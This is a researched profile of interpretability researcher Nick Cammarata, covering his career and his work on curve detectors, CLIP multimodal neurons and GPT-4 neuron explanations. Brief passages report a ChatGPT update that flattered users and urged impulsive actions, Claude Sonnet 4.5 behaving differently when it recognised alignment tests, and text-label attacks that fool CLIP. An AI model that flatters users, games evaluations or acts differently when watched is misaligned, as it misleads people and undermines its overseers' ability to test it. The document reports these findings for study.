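# Nick Cammarata: career, interpretability research and public writing on minds

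## His career in press reports and company records

Nick Cammarata is a researcher at Goodfire, a San Francisco company that builds tools for looking inside AI models. He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks and why they produce their outputs. Before Goodfire, he worked in Chris Olah's small research group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and led papers on neurons that detect curves. He started out as a teenage programmer and was in the first class of Thiel Fellows in 2011. He also writes as @nickcammarata about jhana, a set of deep states of absorption that Buddhist texts describe.

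### What interpretability researchers study

Engineers choose the layout of a neural network, but a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until the network does well on its examples. The finished network may classify photographs or write essays, but a person who reads through the numbers learns almost nothing about how it does this.

The basic unit is the neuron, which computes a single number, its activation, from the units before it. A weight is the learned strength of the connection between two neurons. Activity in the first neuron raises the second's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. A circuit is a group of connected features, with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. For example,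 if one neuron in an image model fires for windows, another fires for wheels, and both have positive weights to a third that fires for cars, they form a small circuit that detects a car from its parts.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, Olah compared an unexplained network to computer code with the variable definitions removed. On this view, researchers have to find out what each neuron responds to before they can make sense of the weights, because they can't interpret a strong connection between two neurons they don't understand.

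The first step is hard because a neuron's response can have several explanations. One of Olah's examples, a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs, could be detecting dog heads, snouts, or a texture of fur found only on heads. To decide, the researchers used feature visualization, which generates an image that makes a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. The image for this neuron showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head, which favoured the dog-head explanation. For the second step, they could edit the network and see what went wrong. When they removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

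Most of this work was on InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014 with about 10,000 neurons. According to Olah, the researchers understood roughly 3,000 of them quite well. Some of the rest were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several things with no obvious relation. The best-known one fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons were the main reason to doubt that the method would ever cover a whole network, and they come up again later in Cammarata's career.

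The practical argument for interpretability is that testing a model from the outside can miss problems. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot extremely flattering and prone to urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release but learned of the problem from users. Someone who could read the network's internal computations might, in principle, have seen the change before the update was released.

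### Programming and the Thiel Fellowship

Newsday (2011) reported on Cammarata that May, when he was an 18-year-old from Newburyport, Massachusetts. In high school he had preferred reading whatever interested him to paying attention in class, but his coding had won him a place in Carnegie Mellon University's computer science program despite his grades. Instead of enrolling that fall, he was going to work on a project, for which Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was offering him $100,000 over two years.

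According to the Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces Inaugural Class of 20 Under 20 Thiel Fellows*, Cammarata had already been programming for a decade, so he must have begun at about eight, and he had worked for Microsoft, Stanford and Mozilla. The foundation did not say in what capacity. IEEE Spectrum's *A Fellowship to Start Businesses, Not College* repeats the Microsoft and Mozilla jobs in nearly the foundation's own words, so it adds little confirmation. David Merfield, his partner on the project, is a better source. He mentioned the same three employers when Drake interviewed him in 2011 for *Thiel Fellow David Merfield*. The two had met about four years earlier on a web design forum, where Cammarata had posted a project for criticism and Merfield offered to help. They then did freelance design for companies that, Merfield said, did not know they were hiring 16- and 17-year-olds.

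Their project, OPEN, was a tool for teachers to make online lessons that their own students would watch at home. This would free class time for problems and discussion, which teachers call flipping the classroom. Merfield's complaint was that teachers have 40 or 50 minutes a day with their students and spend much of that time lecturing.

Accounts of how OPEN began differ. Merfield told Drake that he and Cammarata had discussed the gap in online lesson tools in November 2010, although according to Drake's introduction the pair had been developing the platform for several years. John Marbach, a third teenager, wrote in blog posts from the spring of 2011, including *Walking On A Dream*, that he came across the fellowship in late December 2010 and contacted Merfield and Cammarata at once. The three then settled on education as the thing to change and applied as a team before the New Year. Marbach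 wrote his posts while the application was still pending, which makes them more credible, but the two versions may describe a conversation in November and a later decision to apply in December.

The finalists gathered in San Francisco that spring. The team's three members interviewed with board members of the foundation, and then Marbach gave the whole two-minute pitch to more than 75 people. They had felt strongest on the evidence of demand and how the product would make money, and weakest on how they would get it to teachers. When the foundation announced the class in May, it listed only Cammarata and Merfield under OPEN. Marbach was also a fellow, but with a separate classroom-video start-up called Ingenic.

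The Thiel Foundation had planned to take 20 fellows but chose 24 from more than 400 applicants under twenty. The fellowship drew criticism from the start. Vivek Wadhwa, then director of research at Duke University's Center for Entrepreneurship, objected in Newsday that it presented rare successes like Mark Zuckerberg's as something anyone could repeat. Cammarata said it was "the perfect point in our lives" for such a project. Merfield, more cautious, said most fellows were deferring enrolment or taking leave and could go back if they failed.

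Merfield and Cammarata planned OPEN's first real test for that fall, a private trial in some 250 classrooms across 22 countries. Merfield said about 5,000 teachers had visited the application page in its first 24 hours and a couple of hundred had applied. It is unclear whether the trial took place on that scale or how it went.

The public record is thinnest for the next eight years. me.sh's *Nick Cammarata*, an unsigned profile that gives no dates, credits him with several start-ups and says he attended Carnegie Mellon. No stronger source confirms the start-ups. The university claim conflicts with the 2011 reporting unless he enrolled later. He was certainly admitted, so a careless compiler could easily have mistaken admission for attendance.

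### OpenAI and the Clarity Team

Cammarata was working with Olah by 2019, when the two found a circuit in InceptionV1, according to his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The circuit went into *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced circuits research to readers of Distill, an online machine learning journal. Cammarata is not known to have explained how he moved from education software to machine learning, or to have said which month he joined OpenAI. The 2019 discovery is the earliest firm evidence of his work in the field, and he was on OpenAI's staff by 2020.

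His group there was the Clarity Team. Olah gave it as his affiliation on the first of the 2020 slides, and on the last he listed its members as Ludwig Schubert, Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov, which makes five people counting Olah. *Zoom In* has six authors, those five and Shan Carter, whom Olah's slide lists among "our friends at other orgs."

The team's Slack channel had more than 300 members, though only about 20 were active and about ten researchers, from several institutions, were working on circuits projects. Olah challenged this community to understand one neural network completely. He wrote that no one understood any non-trivial network at the time, and that InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate because so much work had already gone into it.

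Olah then left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, and was working there when he gave 80,000 Hours the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. It is unclear what happened to the Clarity Team as a unit after that, but some of the work continued and Cammarata stayed at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander placed him there in October 2022, and in May 2023 OpenAI published a paper, with Cammarata as second author, on using one language model to explain the neurons of another.

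Cammarata had left OpenAI by 15 August 2024, when the funding announcement *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) quoted him as "a leading interpretability researcher formerly at OpenAI." He probably left after May 2023, but he may have left a little earlier, since a paper can come out after one of its authors has gone.

### Goodfire

Cammarata was not yet part of Goodfire. Deng introduced the founders (Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam) as the team and quoted Cammarata separately as an endorser. Goodfire was then a young start-up with $7 million to spend on tools that would let developers inspect and edit the models they used. It later raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic.

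Cammarata probably joined Goodfire between mid-August 2024 and late May 2025. The company does not seem to have announced his hiring, but *Painting With Concepts Using Diffusion Model Latents*, a piece on image generators dated 27 May 2025, has him as the first of five authors. It appears in a list of company posts on the page of Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. A byline on a company blog is weaker evidence than an employment notice, but the later record confirms that he joined the company.

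He signed the October 2026 essay as a Goodfire researcher. It runs to about 26,000 words and returns to InceptionV1, the network he had studied at OpenAI. Cammarata argues that he and others had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He also argues that most neurons, even in very large language models, have a function a person can understand. He describes a version of InceptionV1 with ordinary changes to its architecture, but the same size and training data, as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. This comes close to meeting the challenge Olah had set in 2020, though with a modified version of the network.

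The essay brought him more press attention than anything since the fellowship. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, he had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, and changed his mind partly because of the neuron for cats and cars, which he now thinks responds to a V shape common to both. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure conflicts less directly with Cammarata's claim than it appears to, because someone can say what most neurons respond to and still be very far from explaining how a model arrives at an answer.

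In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer about a possible acquisition or partnership. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to work out how their company's AI had caused security breaches. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. That article described Cammarata as "a onetime OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire," which is the latest firm evidence of where he works.

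### Whether he started interpretability at OpenAI

The evidence doesn't fully support the statement that Cammarata "started" OpenAI's interpretability team. Olah presented the Clarity Team's work in 2020 and is the first author of *Zoom In*, with Cammarata second. The line of research is also older than the team. Olah cited a 2017 paper of his own among earlier reports of neurons that track something meaningful, two years before the first dated record of Cammarata in the field. Presenting the work and being first author don't establish who founded the team, and Olah credited his collaborators with "all the good stuff" in the talk, but it would be odd to leave Olah out of an account of how the team began.

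Goodfire makes a more modest claim on its company page, where it says its staff includes "founding members of interpretability efforts" at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without naming them. The description fits McGrath, who founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Cammarata, who was one of the five people on OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2020.

In the 2026 essay, Cammarata says he started the project at OpenAI that led to the May 2023 paper, which is a narrower claim than having started a team. Steven Bills is the paper's first author, which is consistent with Cammarata's account, since the person who starts a project often doesn't do most of the work on it. Perhaps the claim about a team grew out of this one as people repeated it. Cammarata shares credit for the earlier circuits work, writing that "Chris Olah and I found the circuit."

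## The curve-detector experiments and his part in them

Cammarata's research with Olah appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that Distill began publishing in March 2020. Its question was what researchers would find if they went through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, trying to understand each one and its connections.

The thread lists its participants alphabetically, apart from two names at the end, so the usual citation, "Cammarata et al.", doesn't show that he led it. He is also first on the two papers about curves, where the names are not alphabetical, so the order there is better evidence of his role.

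### The three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the thread with three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network, and people can understand them. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, though a single neuron is often enough.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too.
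3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

They called the claims speculative and modelled them on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their own last claim had the least support. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1, but described this evidence as anecdotal.

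Some researchers took it for granted that networks contain neurons that detect eyes or cars, while others thought that networks respond mainly to texture and that people had misread these neurons. Curves made a good test case because they are only a small step from edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

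### What neuron 3b:379 responds to

*Curve Detectors* (2020) is about ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The team used only one of them, number 379, for the most laborious experiments.

InceptionV1 applies each neuron at many positions across an image. At each position, the neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. The total for 3b:379 averages about −200, so it usually outputs zero and fires in 11% of cases.

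The team started with feature visualization and got curves every time, even when they pushed the procedure towards more varied images. This is good evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire, because the procedure builds each image to raise the neuron's activation. But these are extreme images, and a neuron could respond to something else when it fires weakly. So the team also looked at photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train the network, across the whole range of activations. The strongest responses came from clean curves, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

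Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The researchers checked this using attribution. Before the cut-off at zero, the neuron's total is the sum of the activations of neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by its weight. The researchers could therefore work out how much each earlier neuron had added or subtracted, and where in the image. When they turned these contributions into pictures, they saw that the curves in the photographs were responsible for the neuron's activation.

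Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. The team had sampled equally from each band of activation so that the set would include enough of the rare strong responses. His labels matched the activations closely when these were strong, but the neuron also fired for many images in which he had seen no curve. Attribution pictures showed faint curves in many of these. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was really there. The paper calls the neuron "a superhuman curve detector" in these cases. That may be right, but it is a convenient reading, and the people who interpreted the attribution pictures already expected to find curves.

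The labels had a further problem, which was that strong responses are so rare that they barely show up in a count of the neuron's firings. The team therefore used "contribution to expected value," which multiplies each activation by its probability. Suppose a neuron is silent in 90 cases out of 100, has an activation of 1 in nine, and an activation of 50 in one. Its average activation is (9 × 1 + 1 × 50) / 100 = 0.59. The strong response is a tenth of the firings but accounts for 0.50 of the 0.59, or about 85%.

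By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the activity of 3b:379. The authors attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. That figure would not be convincing on its own, so the case that the neuron detects curves depends more on the experiments with drawn curves, where nobody had to judge what was in the image.

The team generated curves of every orientation and a wide range of radii. The most effective curves raised a curve-detector neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the team rounded the corners into arcs, so the neuron was not simply responding to anything with the right slope.

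The team also tested the other curve neurons in the layer. As they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's response weakened and the next began to fire. To show a whole family at once, Cammarata devised the radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which the angle represents a curve's orientation and the distance from the centre represents the response. The plot for 3b had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team attributed these gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations.

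### How the network builds a curve detector

These experiments established what the neurons respond to, but not how the network computes those responses. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked that out from the weights in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

A curve detector gets its main inputs from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve. At each point along an arc, an early detector that finds a short piece of curve along the tangent adds to the later detector's input. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. An arc that bends the right way therefore raises this input along its whole length, while one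 that bends the other way lowers it. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation, so an explanation of one detector largely covers the others.

The team then tested its explanation by building a curve detector by hand. Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying them from InceptionV1. When the team showed both networks the same drawn curves, the hand-built neurons responded much as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. They handled colour and texture less well than the originals.

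This is unusually strong evidence, because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced a working detector. It does not prove that the original neurons do nothing else, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

### Who did what

Distill papers end with an author contribution note. The notes on the two curve papers divide the main work like this:

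| Work | Credit |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the curve neurons form a family, and the first experiments on them (mid-2018) | Olah |
| Radial tuning curve | Cammarata |
| Hand-labelling | Olah's proposal, Cammarata's labelling |
| Using attribution to find out why images excite the neuron | Cammarata |
| Code for tracing curves in images | Goh |
| How lines and edges build curves | Olah for the first understanding, Cammarata for the details |
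| Hand-built network | Olah, with Cammarata expanding it for the paper |
| Infrastructure for running many experiments | Schubert |

Olah often had the first idea, and Cammarata turned it into a thorough investigation. The note in *Zoom In* gives a similar history of the wider research. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern in circuits. Cammarata then traced much larger and deeper circuits and greatly increased the number of neurons the team could explain. Schubert studied a different family, the high-low frequency detectors, in detail. Olah wrote most of *Zoom In*, and Cammarata helped frame and revise it. The two wrote the curve papers together with help from colleagues.

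It is fair to say that Cammarata led the detailed study of curve detectors, but not that he started it. Little else about his part is clear from the notes, which the authors wrote about their own work. They warned that the contributions were hard to separate, partly because they had begun with a single paper on curves and later split it into three. They also wrote that Cammarata and Olah "iterated" on experiments, without specifying who had which idea or how much time each person spent.

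### Objections to the curve work

Most of the labelling evidence comes from Cammarata's judgments about one neuron, 3b:379. The authors said they concentrated on it because the manual work was so slow, and that the same ideas applied to the whole family of curve detectors. The tests with drawn curves and rotated photographs support that claim, since they covered other neurons and did not depend on Cammarata's judgment. But a second labeller would have shown how much of the mismatch between his labels and the neuron's responses was human error.

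The drawn curves also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and his co-authors conceded that curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust" and said they had seen the same problem as early as the network's second layer. This does not refute their main claim, because a neuron can detect curves in ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool. But its usual responses may not hold when an adversary chooses the input.

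Another objection is how long the work took. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Its ten neurons make up about 0.1% of InceptionV1, which is itself tiny by current standards. The team replied that they had grasped the basics at first glance and spent the months on detail and on methods other researchers could reuse. This is a reasonable answer for features as familiar as curves. To show that the approach also works for less obvious features, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred patterns on the other. Nobody on the team had expected to find them. They seem to help the network locate the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background.

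Polysemantic neurons were the hardest problem, and *Zoom In* offered no solution. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't consider them separately. *Zoom In* also described how such neurons may arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer has none and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

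"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls this superposition and suggests that it saves neurons. A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly so. The network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, although the features interfere with each other somewhat. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can use the pattern of activity to detect which one is present.

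Superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, but the evidence for it in 2020 was a few examples, one of which is now in doubt. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, explicitly denied that the neuron for cats and cars was detecting something they have in common. Cammarata's later explanation, that the neuron detects a V shape found in both, contradicts this.

### The missing curve detectors

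If a layer stores features across several neurons, a search that goes neuron by neuron will miss some of them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split another network's activations into many features, few of them active at once. It approximates the activations at one position in an image as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

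where x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that feature. Training penalises large values of f, so most of them end up at zero. For layer 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as neurons.

Some of the features closely matched the curve detectors Cammarata and his colleagues had found, and others filled gaps in their radial plot. Gorton also split a double-curve neuron into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. The remaining feature shrank as she increased the penalty, which suggests that the double curve was partly a product of the method's settings. She called the paper a very early report and presented examples rather than a systematic survey. Even so, the original team had missed some members of the curve family, which was the best-studied in the network.

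A later paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), describes a method that groups several directions into a block, so that one block can represent a continuous quantity such as an angle. In InceptionV1, a single block covered every orientation of curve. On this view, the original neurons and Gorton's features are both parts of one continuous representation. The neurons do respond to curves, but a single direction may be too small a unit to describe how the network stores orientation.

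The universality claim has held up better, at least for curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in vision transformers, a newer kind of image model with a very different architecture. It reuses Cammarata's radial plot to show features that together cover all angles. But these features came from a sparse autoencoder, and in every layer, people giving blind ratings found such features easier to interpret than individual neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also recommends studying sparse features instead of neurons, and reports that different ways of visualizing the same neuron gave inconsistent pictures. Its automated comparison was a small pilot, with 100 neurons and 100 sparse features.

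Researchers who study circuits in language models now usually look for the smallest set of connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tries to bring that approach to vision transformers, and contrasts it with earlier research on vision models, which centred on neurons and features.

### Whether full reverse engineering is still the goal

Researchers on the Circuits thread hoped that small, well-understood pieces would add up to an explanation of a whole network. Some of the field's leading researchers have since lost confidence in that approach. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had grown more pessimistic since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. In late 2025 Google DeepMind published a summary of the team's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability,"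 and Nanda presented it in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering seemed far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but it was unclear how useful those improvements were. In a practical test, the team predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but the prediction was largely wrong.

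They now recommend choosing a task that bears on the safety of future AI and using the simplest method that works. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in alignment tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had fixed a broken test without fully explaining the model or how it recognises tests.

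One commenter objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their practical impact, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working that way. According to the post, some researchers should still pursue basic questions, and more ambitious goals might succeed with time. Its claim is about where the next researcher would do the most good, which is hard to settle from either side's results so far.

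Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that if people don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and that future systems may be very different from current ones. He also cited progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour in a language model. Attention heads are components that move information between words. His team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

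The comparison makes the newer work look better than it is, because his team trained new models to have sparse connections instead of explaining an existing model. Gao acknowledged this, and said that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding. A commenter raised the more basic problem that AI systems absorb so much detail about the world that no person could hold a full explanation in mind.

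The debate was still open in November 2026, when Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They credited the Circuits programme and earlier visualization work with laying the foundation for modern mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations. They listed pragmatic and ambitious research among six approaches, none of them best for every purpose, and repeated Gao's warning that current tools fall far short of a comprehensive understanding. Cammarata's October essay puts him firmly on the ambitious side. He is also looking at individual neurons again, unlike much of the recent work on image models.

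## Later research on CLIP, language models and image generators

Cammarata and his colleagues took months to explain the ten neurons that detect curves. In his later work at OpenAI, he studied neurons that respond to much more abstract subjects, such as celebrities and emotions, and then helped use a language model to explain neurons. At Goodfire, he was first author on a project that lets people edit pictures by changing an image generator's features.

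### People and ideas in CLIP

In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that responded to one person in almost any form. One fired for photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. OpenAI trained CLIP's image network and text network together on captioned images from the internet. The paper is about the image network, whose neurons can respond to a word only if it appears in the picture.

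For each neuron, the researchers used feature visualization and looked up the photographs that activated it most. They also drew English words as images to see which words it responded to. A single generated image can't easily show everything such a neuron detects, so Goh adapted feature visualization to steer the image towards a theme, such as faces or text.

The best-known example is the Spider-Man neuron. It fired for photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, for comic drawings and spider icons, and for a picture of the word "spider." For comparison, the researchers showed a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people, which fired for photographs of faces but barely responded to drawings or text. A costume, an icon and a printed word look very different, so this is good evidence that the CLIP neuron responds to a subject and not to one visual pattern.

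The team checked how typical such neurons were by examining 50 neurons from the same layer. They considered 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and 6% remained unexplained. The sample was small, and the team made the judgments itself.

CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team never found a neuron for the city.

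Cammarata also studied weaker responses, using the blind labelling method from the curve research. The team sorted about 650 images for a neuron that detects Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while pictures of associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker responses. Images related to black and gay rights pushed the neuron's total well below zero. The sample had only four such images, so the team collected 20 more through image searches and got the same result.

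Another neuron responded most strongly to the word "Ghana." Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which were much more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the images that activated it most would have missed this.

### Fooling CLIP with a written label

If a word can activate the same neurons as an object, text in a picture might make CLIP misidentify the object. The researchers first tested this with handwritten labels on household objects. They then added text at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the model's top prediction changed to the target class. In one example, CLIP's top prediction for a photograph of a Chihuahua was correct, at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the photograph, the top prediction was pizza, at 83.7%.

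*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists these success rates:

| Added text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the best attack's success rate as 97%. The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels, and without it the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The team chose words that worked, so an arbitrary label would probably succeed less often. But they found three of the four attacks in the table by checking which text the neurons responded to. Studying individual neurons helped them predict a mistake by the whole model, which is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a neuron.

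### Cammarata's part in the CLIP paper

The author contribution note lists Goh as research lead and credits him with discovering the multimodal neurons. He and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the label attacks, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests.

Cammarata made the connection with neurons in the brain that became the paper's framing. He labelled more than 1,500 images to make the labelling plots. He also discovered that totals below zero are often meaningful and that a neuron's medium and strong responses can differ in kind. He wrote the sections on identity and emotions and found that CLIP builds complex emotions from simpler ones. For example, the text "I feel jealous" corresponded to a combination of neurons for success and grumpiness. The team cleaned up these combinations by hand, so they are tidier than what CLIP computes.

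In *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of university course notes, Sheridan Feucht found the comparison between CLIP's neurons and "Halle Berry" neurons in the brain a little odd, since CLIP's training requires it to connect images with high-level meanings. She added that the brain findings are contentious and that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the neuroscientists behind them, has come to doubt that line of work. The tests on CLIP do not depend on the comparison.

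The paper also contains an early hint of Cammarata's later doubts about polysemantic neurons. Many of CLIP's polysemantic neurons had what the authors called "suspicious links" between their meanings. One, for example, responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The authors still thought InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars had two unrelated meanings, because feature visualization had produced both a complete cat head, with whiskers, and the metal corners of a car.

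### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

Large models have too many neurons for people to label images or text by hand for each one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this work for the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI language model.

GPT-4 is given passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation, such as "words about films." In a separate step, GPT-4 uses the explanation, without the real activations, to predict how strongly the neuron will activate at each token of other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

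Suppose the neuron's real activations on the words "The actor ate lunch" are 0, 8, 0 and 0. From "words about films," GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0. This gives a perfect correlation of 1, because only the pattern counts and not the scale. A vaguer explanation, "nouns," might lead it to predict 0, 10, 0 and 10. Subtracting the averages leaves −2, 6, −2, −2 for the real activations and −5, 5, −5, 5 for the predictions. The products of the paired numbers add up to 40, and the squares add up to 48 and 100, so the score is

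40 / √(48 × 100) ≈ 0.58

One mistaken word has cost the explanation about 40% of its score.

A good prediction doesn't establish what the neuron does for the model, so the researchers also replaced the real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe this second test as the paper's gold standard. The team mostly relied on correlation because the test took a lot of compute.

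They used GPT-4 to produce explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts at about 0.33% of the total. Outside researchers later counted about 1,700, or 0.6%. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers, and the method worked less well on larger models.

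Polysemantic neurons may be part of the reason, since a short explanation can't cover several unrelated meanings. The team also searched one layer for directions, or combinations of neurons, that were easier to explain. These scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons, but the comparison favours the directions because the search adjusted them to raise this score.

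### Who had the idea

According to the paper's contribution statement, Cammarata "effectively started the project" with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. William Saunders devised the simulation and scoring, and he and Jeff Wu led and managed the project. Cammarata and Saunders built the website for viewing neurons, and Cammarata made the first working version of a procedure for revising explanations.

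Saunders gave a similar account after resigning from OpenAI in February 2024. He wrote that he had worked to refine an idea of Cammarata's into a method for generating explanations with a language model. He was summarising his own career and had no obvious reason to credit someone else with the idea, so his statement is good support for Cammarata's claim to have started the project. OpenAI's announcement could mislead readers on this point because it doesn't list Cammarata as an author and credits him only for figures.

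### Criticism of the scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and searched a large body of text for other words that made the neuron fire. The neurons fired for only 64% of the words that fitted, and only half of the words that made them fire matched the explanation. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. Christopher Potts, a co-author of the paper, later criticised Cammarata's 2026 essay.

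The original scores could miss such errors because they used only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. For example, if a neuron fires only for "2000" and GPT-4's explanation is "2000 and 2001," the explanation can still get a perfect score because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random passages.

Huang and co-authors also tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2 XL's answers. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons controlled the concepts named in their explanations. The test is demanding, since a neuron may contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone, but the result counts against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit.

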